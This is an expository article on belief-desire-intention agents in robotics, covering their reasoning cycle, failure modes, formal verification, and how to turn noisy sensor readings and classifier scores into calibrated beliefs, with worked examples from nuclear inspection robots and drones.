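# Trustworthiness of Belief-Desire-Intention Agents in Safety-Relevant Settings

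## What BDI agents are and why their deployment raises safety concerns

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that holds explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, and acts by choosing plans from a library that programmers wrote in advance. Researchers build such agents to make high-level decisions in robots and vehicles, such as where to go next or when to give up on a task, while conventional control software reads the sensors and drives the motors. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) includes a pilotless aircraft and a driverless car in a platoon among its examples.

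The terms belief, desire and intention have narrow technical meanings here. A belief is an entry in the agent's belief base, the set of statements it currently holds about itself, its surroundings and other agents. A belief such as "the way to waypoint B is blocked" could be false. A desire, or goal, is something the agent should bring about; many BDI languages represent it as an event for which the library contains plans. An intention is a plan the agent has adopted and is partway through executing.

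### From a theory of intention to programming languages

The idea began in philosophy, where Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treated intentions as elements of partial plans of action. Someone who has decided to take the morning train does not keep reconsidering that decision. They can choose a carriage and seat later, but the plan rules out options that conflict with it. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, applied this idea to machines with limited computing time, where a major role of an agent's plans is to reduce how much further reasoning it has to do.

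According to *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), an agent that keeps its intentions while their conditions hold is also more predictable and thrashes less. The paper applies the same idea to agents built on generative models, where a queue of tool calls serves as the intention. But an agent must also drop, suspend or replace an intention when circumstances change, and how often it checks for such changes affects safety. A patrol robot can drive into a blocked aisle if it reconsiders too rarely, or never finish its patrol if it reconsiders constantly.

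The Procedural Reasoning System of the 1980s was an early BDI implementation. Anand Rao's AgentSpeak(L), published in 1996, reduced the approach to a small abstract language, and Jason is a working platform for an extended AgentSpeak. Louise Dennis and Berndt Farwer presented Gwendolen in 2008 as a language for agents that a tool can verify. The Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN) is more abstract and leaves out implementation details such as data structures. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling and verifying BDI agents with bigraphs*, describe CAN as a superset of AgentSpeak with concurrency, recovery from failed plans, and goals that state a condition to reach. They also warn those choosing between the two kinds of language that checking an implementation shows how the system will operate, which may differ from how it should operate under the language's definition. Language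 design continues, for example in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026).

### One pass through the reasoning cycle

Consider a small wheeled robot that patrols waypoints A, B and C in a nuclear waste store and takes a radiation reading at each. It resembles the rover in a worked example by Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*. There the store holds low-level waste in steel drums, and the rover has to keep a set distance from the drums and avoid high-radiation areas if it can. Suppose the robot is driving from A to B, and its plan library contains this plan:

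```
obstacle(b) : heading(b) and not hot(c)  <-  stop; drive(c); measure(c)
```

A plan has the general form "event : context condition ← body". The triggering event, before the colon, is what the plan responds to, in this case a new belief that something blocks the way to B. The context condition specifies when the plan is applicable. Here, the robot must believe that it is heading for B and hold no belief that C is highly radioactive. The body, after the arrow, lists the steps. Besides actions, these can include testing, adding or deleting a belief, or raising a further event that calls another plan, much as one routine calls another in ordinary programming.

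The agent then runs through a cycle:

1. **Percept.** The laser scanner returns a list of distances. Ordinary code compares the shortest one with a threshold and passes the agent a percept, a symbolic statement derived from sensor data: `obstacle(b)`.
2. **Belief update.** The percept goes to a belief revision function, whose job, according to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), is to keep incoming percepts from contradicting the beliefs already there. The agent deletes `clear(b)` and adds `obstacle(b)`.
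3. **Event.** The change of belief counts as an event that needs a response. An operator's instruction would arrive as an event too.
4. **Relevant plans.** The agent collects every plan whose triggering event matches. Say there are two, the one above and a fallback that stops the robot and calls the operator.
5. **Applicable plans.** It keeps those whose context conditions follow from the belief base. Both survive, since the fallback's condition is always true.
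6. **Intention.** It selects one, perhaps because the programmer listed it first, and adopts the body as an intention. In CAN the other plan stays available as a backup.
7. **Action.** It executes one step of one intention. The `stop` command goes to the motor controller, and the cycle starts again with fresh percepts before `drive(c)` gets its turn.

The language does not specify which event this cycle handles, which applicable plan it selects or which intention it advances. Programmers usually settle these choices with a fixed order.

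A working BDI agent can have just one plan. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a Gwendolen agent on an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled commercial robot, in a nuclear inspection task. Standard navigation software drove the robot. The agent's only plan was to issue a stop command, overriding the navigation, when it received the percept `too_close`, which meant the scanner had reported something nearer than 5 cm. The term "BDI agent" can therefore refer to a robot's whole decision-maker or to a component with a single safety function.

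### Where the cycle can go wrong

*Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) explains why deploying BDI systems raises concerns about trustworthiness. Each concern applies to part of the inspection robot's cycle.

Sensor noise reaches the agent through its percepts. A reflection off a steel drum can give a falsely short distance, which the threshold code turns into `obstacle(b)`, the same statement a real crate would produce. The robot then abandons B unnecessarily. Missing a real crate is worse, because without a percept there is no event to trigger a plan. A traditional belief base cannot record that a statement is only probable. Archibald and Xu's group replaces it with a compact epistemic state, which records the weight of evidence for and against each statement.

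Incomplete information can cause harm through a plan's context condition. `not hot(c)` holds if the robot has measured C and found it cool, but also if the robot has never been to C. This problem is not limited to our invented plan. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes a Gwendolen agent for a robot in a waste store, with a plan whose condition is the absence of the beliefs `danger_red` and `danger_orange`, which indicate radiation at the current location. With a condition of that form, the robot can proceed when its radiation sensor has failed silently, unless other software detects the fault.

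Some percepts come from a learned model. If an image classifier examines the drums for corrosion, its prediction enters the belief base as `intact(drum7)`, with no measure of uncertainty, and the agent treats it like any other belief. Archibald and colleagues describe a drone whose classifier may mistake a mountain pond for a flood. That error comes from the classifier, so reviewing the agent's plans would not reveal it.

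An agent must also decide how much weight to give reports from other agents. Suppose the robot has measured C as cool and a second robot reports it as hot. With a simple belief base, the first robot either ignores the report or overwrites its own measurement. Archibald and colleagues argue that such information should strengthen or weaken an existing belief rather than simply cancel it, partly because an agent that takes every message as fact is vulnerable to attack by anyone who can send it one.

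The plans can also be at fault. If the programmer leaves out `not hot(c)`, the robot drives into a radiation field even if all its beliefs are true. If nobody wrote a plan for a blocked route to C, the agent has no prepared response when the route is blocked. A plan can also do what its programmer intended and still be wrong. Benjumea and colleagues concede that stopping their robot does not guarantee a safe state, since it may stop beside a hazard.

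Plans that are each correct can also obstruct each other, and reading either plan alone would not reveal the problem. In CAN, an action has a precondition and a list of beliefs that it adds and deletes. Suppose `measure(c)` requires the belief `at(c)`, and a low-battery event creates a second intention, starting with `drive(dock)`, just after the robot arrives at C. If the agent advances that intention first, the robot leaves, `at(c)` is deleted, and `measure(c)` can no longer run. Recovery might then send the robot back to C on its remaining battery.

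The problem comes from interleaving, the order in which the agent mixes steps from several intentions. Two intentions with *m* and *n* steps can interleave in (*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! *n*!) ways. With ten steps each, there are 184,756 possible orders, and a third intention of ten steps raises the total past five trillion, without counting variation in sensor readings. Preconditions rule out many of these orders, but a test campaign that samples a few hundred runs is still not guaranteed to include the unsafe one.

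Finally, actuators do not always do what the program commands. Wheels slip and doors stick, and the agent's beliefs may not reflect the failure. The Scout Mini agent's plan issues `stop_moving` and then adds the belief `stopped`, so the belief shows only that the agent gave the command. The agent in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* has plans that wait for the movement software to report a success or failure code, so it can respond to a failed movement. A designer would still want to know how often the whole mission will succeed, which Archibald and colleagues calculate for a robotic submarine.

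The robot can act wrongly when a false belief triggers a sound plan at the wrong moment or when a true belief triggers a faulty plan. Good evidence about the sensors or the plan library alone is therefore of rather little use in predicting what the robot will do.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever they trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes this distinction for relations between people, and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) finds it in both philosophy and psychology. Trust and trustworthiness also depend on the task. An operator might reasonably trust the inspection robot to take readings but not to lift a drum.

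People's trust in a robot does not always match its trustworthiness. They can trust a robot that has only been lucky so far, or distrust one despite excellent evidence that it is trustworthy. Luckcuck and colleagues favour robots that explain their behaviour, and they cite earlier work suggesting that explanations can restore lost trust and compensate for mildly undesirable behaviour. This is a benefit when the robot is sound, but a fluent explanation from an unsound robot would raise the operator's trust without reducing the hazard.

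Engineers can assess whether a system is trustworthy without settling whether anyone really trusts a machine. Many philosophers would say that nobody does, because in their view trust leaves a person open to betrayal, often by relying on the other's goodwill, whereas a broken alarm clock only disappoints. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats trustworthiness as the result of an objective assessment of the system against appropriate standards. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for the same approach to agents built on large language models, in which engineers would treat trustworthiness as rigorously as they already treat latency or accuracy.

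In this sense, calling an agent "trustworthy" is incomplete without specifying the task, the surroundings and the evidence. Benjumea and colleagues do specify these. They recommend their design for robots in bounded, structured environments with well-defined hazards, and they don't claim to have verified the sensor processing, the communication software or the safety of the overall system.

### Why choose BDI over a learned controller

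Researchers in agent programming argue that evidence of this kind is easier to get for a BDI agent than for a controller that learned its behaviour from data. If the inspection robot turns towards C, a log can show that `obstacle(b)` arrived, that `heading(b)` was in the belief base and that `hot(c)` was not. A neural network trained to steer produces the same turn by arithmetic over many weights, and usually no single weight represents "obstacle". Once the BDI agent has adopted the plan, an observer can also tell from it what the agent will probably do next. Because the agent's choices are discrete and follow written rules, a tool can check them all, which is much harder with a large learned policy.

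Luckcuck and colleagues build their architecture on this argument. A BDI agent makes the executive decisions because its logic is what they describe as "(relatively) easy to inspect", and learned components do narrower jobs such as classifying images. An operator could ask the rover why it went to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B, and the software would answer from stored percepts and beliefs. An inspector could ask why the rover can't go to some Waypoint X. The software would run the reasoning cycle on that instruction without moving the rover and report that X is too close to a drum.

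The design is attractive, but the paper presents it as a vision that has not yet been implemented. The research it draws on about which explanations people prefer is also limited, consisting of two user studies with 30 and 38 participants. The larger study found a preference for causal explanations that mention the goal, but its authors suggested that participants might have preferred them because they were longer and more detailed.

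Whoever writes the plans must foresee each situation, decide what the robot should do and state the conditions correctly, then review the plan library when the robot moves to a different store. Agents written in standard BDI languages choose among existing plans and try another when one fails. They do not invent plans, learn from earlier runs or check whether one step will interfere with a later one, unless the programmer adds those abilities.

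This can make the agent brittle. If a drum has rolled across both aisles and no plan's context condition fits, the agent has no graded, roughly sensible response to fall back on. A learned controller trained in many cluttered rooms might cope, but it would be hard to be confident of that beforehand.

Not all of a robot's knowledge can practically be written by hand. Benjumea and colleagues say that it is not effective to write image processing or path planning in Gwendolen, and that their approach needs safety properties that people can encode explicitly. Nuclear operations often meet that condition because they are highly constrained, but other domains may not. In practice, a BDI agent on a real robot usually gets its beliefs from learned or probabilistic components, so the choice is seldom between a BDI robot and a learned robot. The gain in transparency does not extend to those components.

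Within that limit, the argument seems right. It is most convincing for a small supervising agent like the one on the Scout Mini, whose single plan takes a minute to read, and it weakens as the plan library grows. Each of several hundred plans may be easy to understand even if no reader could work out how they interact. The case for BDI then depends more on tools checking the code than on people inspecting it.

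### Ways of checking, and the language of requirements

Testing means running the system, in simulation or on hardware, and comparing what it does with what it should do. Tests can include the real sensors and wheels, but they cover only the runs the tester tried.

Model checking automatically checks every reachable state of a model or program against a formal requirement. The notation M ⊨ φ means that the model M satisfies the requirement φ. Some model checkers work on the agent's actual program instead of a separate model, which avoids any mismatch between the two, but they typically run far more slowly.

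In theorem proving, a computer checks or finds the steps of a proof that the requirement φ follows from ψ, a logical description of the system (⊢ ψ ⇒ φ). The results can be more general than those of model checking, but theorem proving generally takes time and skilled users.

Runtime verification checks a running system's events against a formal requirement. It can catch a fault in a component that nobody modelled, but only when the fault shows up in the events the monitor observes.

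The last three methods need requirements in a precise language, usually temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

| Operator | Symbol | Meaning | Example for the inspection robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | □ | at every moment from now on | □ ¬collision: the robot never collides |
| next | ○ | at the following moment | obstacle → ○ stopped: if there is an obstacle now, the robot has stopped by the next moment |
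| eventually | ◇ | at some moment, now or later | ◇ at(b): the robot reaches B sooner or later |

A "moment" here is a step of the model or program, with no fixed length in seconds. This caused trouble with the safety requirement that the Scout Mini robot must stop immediately when an obstacle is within 5 cm. The model checker that Benjumea and colleagues used supports neither explicit timing nor "next", so they wrote the requirement as □(too_close → ◇ stopped), which means that whenever the robot is too close, it eventually stops. A robot that stopped an hour later would satisfy this formula. The researchers acknowledge the weakness and leave real-time checking to future work.

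The logic also needs operators for what a BDI agent believes and intends. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) use the example of a search-and-rescue robot: once it believes that someone is trapped, it must eventually either believe that the person is free or intend to free them. They replace the requirement □ ¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, with □ B ¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. The second requirement is far easier to check because it needs no accurate model of the physical world. It is also weaker, and Dennis and colleagues state that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its external effects. For example, an agent can satisfy □ B ¬collision while the robot it controls is pushing against a drum that the scanner missed.

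## Turning noisy sensor readings into beliefs

A few lines of ordinary code usually turn a robot's laser scanner readings into a belief such as `obstacle(b)`, and the robot's behaviour can depend on that code as much as on its plans. Coelho and Nogueira (2014), in *Probabilistic Selection in AgentSpeak(L)*, tested the effect of noise in Goldminers, a simulated game in which two teams of Jason agents search a grid for gold. They corrupted a chosen share of percepts and actions, and ran ten games at each noise level. The agents treated each corrupted percept as fact and reasoned from it. At 5% noise, both teams scored clearly lower, including the one that had won an agent-programming contest in 2006.

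The experiment mixes sensing errors with action errors, and lost gold is only a rough stand-in for harm. Comparable measurements on robots seem scarce. *Evaluating BDI agents in ROS* compares Jason with an equivalent Python program for controlling robots, first in navigation and then in task allocation. Those two studies did not support firm conclusions about fault tolerance, so the paper adds a third experiment to examine it.

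### Thresholds, persistence and hysteresis

The simplest rule compares one reading with one threshold. Suppose the inspection robot should believe `obstacle(b)` when something is within 50 cm, and the scanner's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If a crate stands at 52 cm, about 16% of readings fall below 50 cm. At ten readings a second, the agent gains a false belief more than once a second and then loses it. Lowering the threshold to 46 cm removes nearly all of these false beliefs, but the robot then misses a crate at 48 cm on 84% of readings.

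A persistence rule requires several qualifying readings in a row. If the errors are independent, three consecutive readings from the crate at 52 cm all fall below 50 cm only 0.4% of the time. But the rule delays detection. The third reading arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a robot moving at one metre per second covers 20 cm in that time, four times the distance at which the Scout Mini agent has to stop. The rule also makes detection less reliable near the threshold, since three consecutive readings from a crate at 48 cm all fall below 50 cm only about 60% of the time.

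Hysteresis stops the flickering by using two thresholds. The agent might adopt the belief below 50 cm and drop it only above 60 cm. However, a belief caused by one false low reading now lasts until a reading exceeds 60 cm, and the robot keeps waiting for a crate that someone has moved back to 55 cm. Someone reading the log also can't tell from a distance of 55 cm alone whether the agent held the belief.

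These rules need very little computation and leave the plan library unchanged. Persistence and hysteresis can also reduce the agent's workload, because a flickering belief produces a stream of events. Pantoja et al. (2016), in *ARGO*, found that generating an event for every percept can create a bottleneck in a Jason robot's reasoning cycle. In some of their collision tests with a ground vehicle, filtering the percepts prevented the crash. *Experimental analysis of the effect of filtering perceptions in BDI agents* (2018) proposes a filter inside the Jason interpreter that removes irrelevant percepts to save processing time. A filter can also discard a percept that a plan needs, so whoever writes it must know which beliefs each plan depends on.

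### Probabilities

None of these rules records how sure the agent should be. The agent can instead store a probability for each statement and update it with Bayes' theorem, which combines its earlier probability with how likely the new reading would be if the statement were true and if it were false.

*Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* gives an example in which a robot's position sensor is never wrong by more than one unit. After a reading of 11, the robot assigns probability 4/7 to position 10, 2/7 to position 11 and 1/7 to position 12. A program that stored the reading as its belief would place the robot at position 11, which is half as likely as position 10.

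To turn noisy readings into probabilities, an engineer has to measure the sensor's error rates and choose starting probabilities. The beliefs may also depend on each other, and a full joint probability table for 20 yes-or-no beliefs has 1,048,576 entries. Coelho and Nogueira point out that an existing plan's context condition has to match entries in the belief base, so replacing those entries with a joint probability distribution breaks the matching. They propose leaving the beliefs unchanged and using probabilities only to select which intention to advance, but they had not yet implemented this.

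### Compact epistemic states

A compact epistemic state is a compromise that stores two numbers for each statement separately. *Managing Different Sources of Uncertainty in a BDI Framework* (Bauters, McAreavey and colleagues, 2017) defines it for BDI agents, and Archibald and colleagues use a version with integer weights. Each statement *a* has a pair (μ⁺, μ⁻), where μ⁺ is the weight of evidence for *a* and μ⁻ is the weight against it. The agent believes *a* if μ⁺ > μ⁻ and believes its negation, ¬*a*, if μ⁺ < μ⁻. If the weights are equal, it believes neither.

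New evidence arrives as a statement with a weight. The input (*a*, *m*) adds *m* to μ⁺, and (¬*a*, *m*) adds *m* to μ⁻. Archibald and colleagues illustrate this with three statements that all start at (0, 0) and four inputs:

| Input | *a* | *b* | *c* | What the agent now believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | nothing |
| (¬*c*, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | ¬*c* |
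| (*a*, 4) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | *a*, ¬*c* |
| (*b*, −3) | (4, 0) | (−3, 0) | (0, 2) | *a*, ¬*b*, ¬*c* |
| (¬*a*, 3) | (4, 3) | (−3, 0) | (0, 2) | *a*, ¬*b*, ¬*c* |

The third input has a negative weight, which lowers the evidence for *b* below zero, so the agent believes ¬*b* although the weight against *b* is still 0. The last input weakens the belief in *a* without overturning it. The pair (4, 3) leads to the same belief as (1, 0), but anyone reading the log can also see from it that the evidence conflicts.

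This representation can fix the problem with waypoint C, where the plan's condition `not hot(c)` held even if the robot had never been there. With weights (0, 0), the agent does not believe ¬hot(c), so a plan that requires ¬hot(c) cannot run until the agent has evidence for it. The programmer must still choose the right negation, because Bauters and colleagues' language also includes the weaker `not`, which holds when the two weights are equal. A plan written with `not` would still send the robot to C.

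Archibald and colleagues assume that statements are independent. If the belief base has separate entries for `clear(b)` and `obstacle(b)`, evidence for one does not affect the other, and the agent can believe both. It is safer to keep only `obstacle(b)` and treat "clear" as its negation.

The choice of weights can determine what the agent can do. In Archibald and colleagues' submarine example, the statement `pipe_found` starts at (0, 3), and a favourable scan at low depth changes this to (3, 3). Because this is a tie, the agent doesn't believe it has found the pipe, and none of its plans for surveying the pipe apply. With a starting weight of 2 instead of 3, the same scan would have been enough. Archibald and colleagues suggest weights could come from historical data but don't say how to derive them.

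### When adding weights is Bayesian updating

There is a way to derive them that gives the numbers a definite meaning. Let *h* be a statement and *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ the readings. If the readings are independent of each other once we fix whether *h* is true, Bayes' theorem says:

P(*h* | *r*₁…*r*ₙ) / P(¬*h* | *r*₁…*r*ₙ) = [P(*h*) / P(¬*h*)] × [P(*r*₁ | *h*) / P(*r*₁ | ¬*h*)] × … × [P(*r*ₙ | *h*) / P(*r*ₙ | ¬*h*)]

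The left side is the odds on *h* after the readings. The first factor on the right is the odds before them, and each later factor is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a reading is if *h* is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. So let each reading with a ratio *L* above 1 add log₂ *L* to μ⁺, and each reading with a ratio below 1 add log₂(1/*L*) to μ⁻. Starting from even odds, whose logarithm is zero, we get:

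μ⁺ − μ⁻ = log₂(odds on *h*)

The agent then believes *h* exactly when the probability of *h* is above 1/2, and each unit of weight doubles the odds. Using another base for the logarithm only changes the size of the unit. A starting pair other than (0, 0) represents an earlier opinion about *h*.

If a detector reports 80% of real obstacles and gives a false alarm in 10% of cases without one, an obstacle report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8 and adds 3 to the weight for an obstacle. A "clear" report has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 1 to 4.5, and adds 2.17 to the weight against, which rounds to 2. After two obstacle reports and one "clear" report, the pair of weights is (6, 2) and the odds of an obstacle are 16 to 1. Without rounding, they would be about 14 to 1.

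On this scale, the pair (4, 3) from the table means odds of 2 to 1. Archibald and colleagues do not intend the pair to be read this way. They avoid partially observable models partly because they hold that uncertainty is not always probabilistic or easy to quantify. That is fair when the evidence is an operator's hunch. But if a safety decision depends on a sensor whose errors have been recorded, calibrated weights seem clearly better, because an engineer can check how often statements held at odds of 4 to 1 turn out to be true.

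### Correlated and stale evidence

The derivation assumes that readings are independent, and a robot's readings often aren't. For example, a dark drum may absorb the laser light, so that the scanner misses it every time from the robot's current position. Ten "clear" readings arrive in a second, each adding 2 to the evidence against an obstacle, and the pair for `obstacle(b)` becomes (0, 20). If a camera then detects the drum and its report has a weight of 7, the pair becomes (7, 20), and the agent still believes that the way is clear. If all ten scans failed for the same reason, they carry little more information than one. The pair should then be about (7, 2), which gives odds of 32 to 1 that the drum is there.

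A persistence rule has the same weakness, since a reflection that causes one false reading may well cause the next two. Designers can add weight only after the robot has moved far enough to get a different view, or limit how much any one sensor can contribute. Both remedies need data on how often successive errors occur together. Similar double counting happens when other robots repeat a single sighting.

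Another problem is that old evidence delays changes in belief. Suppose each reading adds one unit of evidence, and a submarine's thruster passes 100 checks and then fails. After 100 contrary readings, the pair is (100, 100) and the agent has no belief either way. It believes that the thruster is broken only after the 101st, which takes 101 seconds at one check per second. Any plan that requires a working thruster still applies until the 100th contrary reading.

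The arithmetic is right for a statement whose truth never changes, but a working thruster can break. Because the order of additions doesn't affect the result, the pair can be the same for a thruster that has just failed and one that has just been repaired.

A designer can make old evidence fade by multiplying both weights by, say, 0.9 before each addition. The weight for a belief then levels off near 10, and seven contrary readings reverse the belief. However, the order of readings now matters, and the agent forgets sound evidence too. Limiting the difference between the weights to 10 also works, but needs 11 contrary readings. Capping each weight separately does not work, because both weights for a failed thruster would stay at 10 and the belief would never reverse.

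Fading also has a gap when the sensor stops reporting. It multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the larger weight stays larger and the agent keeps its last belief indefinitely.

### Acting on an unlikely hazard

Even perfectly calibrated weights can lead to bad decisions if a context condition only tests whether the agent believes something. Let *p* be the probability of an obstacle, and suppose hitting one is 100 times as bad as stopping for nothing. The expected loss is 100*p* for driving on and 1 − *p* for stopping. Stopping is better when 100*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/101, or about 1%. A plan triggered by the belief `obstacle(b)` does not run until *p* passes 1/2.

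If each unit of weight doubles the odds, the robot should stop unless the weight against an obstacle exceeds the weight for it by at least 7. At (1, 7), with weight 1 for an obstacle and 7 against, the agent believes that the way is clear, but the chance of an obstacle is 1 in 65, so the robot should stop. It should also stop at (0, 0), when it has no evidence either way.

A programmer could get this behaviour by starting `obstacle(b)` at (7, 0), but the belief would then reflect the harm of a collision as well as the likelihood of an obstacle. A plan that only logs obstacles would use the same biased belief. A cleaner design leaves the belief unchanged and gives each plan its own threshold. In either design, the threshold is of little use if the probabilities are wrong, which is a particular concern with a classifier's confidence scores.

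### Several kinds of uncertainty in one agent

Bauters and colleagues let a plan's context condition require that one statement is more certain than another. Their language has no numerical thresholds, but a programmer could imitate one by adding a dummy statement with a fixed probability of 1/101 and requiring `obstacle(b)` to be at least as probable as the dummy.

A Global Uncertain Belief set divides an agent's statements into groups, each with its own theory of uncertainty and its own rule for revision. Conditions can join statements from different groups with "and" and "or", but can compare the strength of statements only within a group, because different groups measure uncertainty on different scales.

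In their example, a robot hunts for treasure at three locations and must reach a fourth before its battery runs out. It uses probabilities to represent its beliefs about its own position, which come from sensors. It represents its vague information about the treasure with possibility theory, which records separately how possible a statement and its negation remain given the evidence. The pair (1, 1) means complete ignorance, whereas a probability of 0.5 could mean either ignorance or a well-measured even chance. For its beliefs about the battery, the robot uses weights like those above.

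The robot goes from location 1 to location 2, where it has no information about whether the battery would last for a detour to location 3. A plan with the condition `not sufficientBattery(...)` therefore applies and sends the robot to the pick-up point. The weaker `not` is the cautious choice here because the missing belief is reassuring, but it isn't the cautious choice in `not hot(c)`, where the missing belief is a warning.

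Bauters and colleagues also work out how much computing time this takes. The most general version stores a weight for every combination of true and false statements, so the number of weights grows exponentially with the number of statements. A second version stores weighted formulas, but finding the weight of a formula is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The third accepts evidence only about single statements. Revising a belief then takes one search through a sorted list, at most about ten steps for 1,000 statements. Checking a condition takes one such search for each statement in it.

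This last version is fast enough for a reactive agent, but it cannot take in a report that a drum has fallen in either aisle 1 or aisle 2. Its probabilistic form also replaces the old value with the new one instead of combining them. This avoids stale evidence, but a single bad reading can erase the effect of many good ones. Because it treats statements as independent, the probabilities of the four locations need not sum to 1. After the treasure robot's first move, they sum to 1.04.

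For their evaluation, Bauters and colleagues trace a single simulated treasure hunt step by step. They leave out timings because they have proved the complexity results. The trace shows that the program selects sensible plans, but it doesn't test resistance to noise. The travel plan sets the probability of arrival to 0.99 without any sensor confirming it. In *Uncertain Agentspeak*, Scannell later built a similar extension and demonstrated it in a simulated Mars exploration.

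### Looking again before acting

When a belief is too old or too weak to act on, the agent can check it through active perception, in which the agent's goals determine what it senses. *Employing Agent Beliefs during Fault Diagnosis for IEC 61499 Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dowdeswell, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a building's heating and ventilation controller. Its agent marks each belief about a component as true, false or undetermined. When readings look abnormal, the agent isolates a component, feeds in test values and checks the output.

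One component, a temperature converter, was made to give random outputs some of the time between 70°F and 80°F. The agent missed the fault in some sessions, and the system identified it as intermittent only by comparing several sessions. A single extra check can therefore give false reassurance. The agent also cannot test the temperature sensor directly, so its belief about whether the sensor works stays undetermined, and the sensor remains a possible cause of the fault if everything else passes.

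Silva, Hübner and Becker (2021), in *Active Perception Within BDI Agents Reasoning Cycle*, build such checks into the reasoning cycle. A programmer marks certain beliefs in a context condition and gives each a lifetime. Before the agent commits to a plan, it looks for marked beliefs that are missing or out of date. If it finds any, it runs a sensing plan and restarts the cycle with the new percepts.

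Their example is a rescue drone that carries a buoy to a drowning person. The reported position has a lifetime of one minute. If the drone arrives after that, it searches the area with its camera before dropping the buoy, because the person may have moved or already been rescued. To save effort, the agent can check marked beliefs one at a time and stop as soon as one rules out the plan.

More frequent checks make beliefs more credible but use time and energy, and Silva and colleagues say that the right balance depends on how quickly the surroundings change. The cost threshold offers a way to choose how often to check. Suppose the robot has just seen that an aisle is clear, and the aisle becomes blocked at random, on average once every 100 minutes. The probability of a blockage after *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/100). If a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/101,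 and the belief that the aisle is clear should expire when the probability reaches it, after about one minute.

For the inspection robot, a lifetime on the radiation belief would trigger a measurement before it drove to C. The sensing plan also needs a safety check, because the measurement doesn't protect the robot if it has to enter C to take it. The robot also needs a safe response when sensing is impossible. In one variant that Silva and colleagues describe, an agent with no suitable sensing plan treats the outdated belief as an ordinary one. For a hazard, a fallback plan that stops the robot and calls the operator would be safer.

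## Using the output of machine-learned models as beliefs

When an agent looks again before acting, it often needs a learned classifier to interpret the camera images. Classifiers usually attach a score to each label, such as "flooded, 0.95". Labels with that score may be right far less than 95% of the time, so the agent could become overconfident if it stored the score as a probability or converted it into a weight of evidence.

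### From an image to a belief

Take a drone that photographs the ground one patch at a time and has a plan for reporting floods. A typical route from image to belief has four steps:

1. The network computes one raw number for each class, say 3 for "flooded" and 0 for "dry".
2. A formula called softmax turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total, so "flooded" gets e³/(e³ + e⁰) = 0.95.
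3. Ordinary code picks the class with the highest score, sometimes only if the score passes a threshold.
4. The code sends the agent the percept `flooded(p17)`. The agent adds it as a belief, which triggers a plan.

The last step discards the score. A programmer can keep it by passing `flooded(p17, 0.95)` instead, but softmax guarantees only that the scores are positive and add up to 1, not that 95% of patches with a score of 0.95 are flooded.

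### Rare events

Suppose the detector flags 95% of flooded patches and 5% of dry ones, and 1% of all patches are flooded. Out of 10,000 patches, 100 are flooded, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 dry patches. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are right. The detector is much better at ruling floods out, since only 5 of the 9,410 patches it doesn't flag are flooded.

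Ordinary testing can hide this. If half of the test images show floods, 95% of the alarms in the test are right, and a score of 0.95 is accurate for that test. To correct the score for the real landscape, an engineer multiplies the odds by the ratio of the real odds of a flood to the test odds. If the real odds are 1 to 99, odds of 19 to 1 become 19 to 99, or 16% again. The correction needs an estimate of how common floods are where the drone will fly.

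An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 19, so with additive weights it adds about 4 units of evidence for a flood. But a belief about such a rare event should start with about 7 units against it. One alarm therefore gives (4, 7), and the agent still believes that the patch is dry. A second independent alarm would reverse the belief, but a second photograph of the same pond is hardly independent. Even when the probability of a flood is only 16%, an alarm can justify a minor response such as flying lower for a better view.

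Rare events also make error rates hard to measure. If a test set contains only 30 flooded patches and the detector finds them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still 9.5%. It takes about 300 flooded patches without a miss to bring that bound down to 1%.

### Calibration and what breaks it

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of the labels with a score of 0.8 are correct. Neural networks' scores are often too high. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the raw outputs by a constant before softmax. Engineers choose the constant using labelled images held out from training. For example, dividing the outputs 3 and 0 by 2 lowers the score for "flooded" from 0.95 to 0.82 without changing the label.

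Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, use temperature scaling on a network that predicts whether a mobile robot is on a collision course. They split 49,000 test cases according to whether the calibrated score reached 0.8. The last column below follows from their counts:

| Calibrated score | Collision courses detected | False alarms on safe courses | Collision warnings that were right |
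|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 93% | 5% | 65% |
| below 0.8 | 89% | 50% | 25% |

A confident warning has a likelihood ratio of about 19 and should count as 4 units of evidence, while an unconfident one has a ratio of about 1.8 and should count as only 1. A controller can therefore trust confident predictions more and act cautiously after the others.

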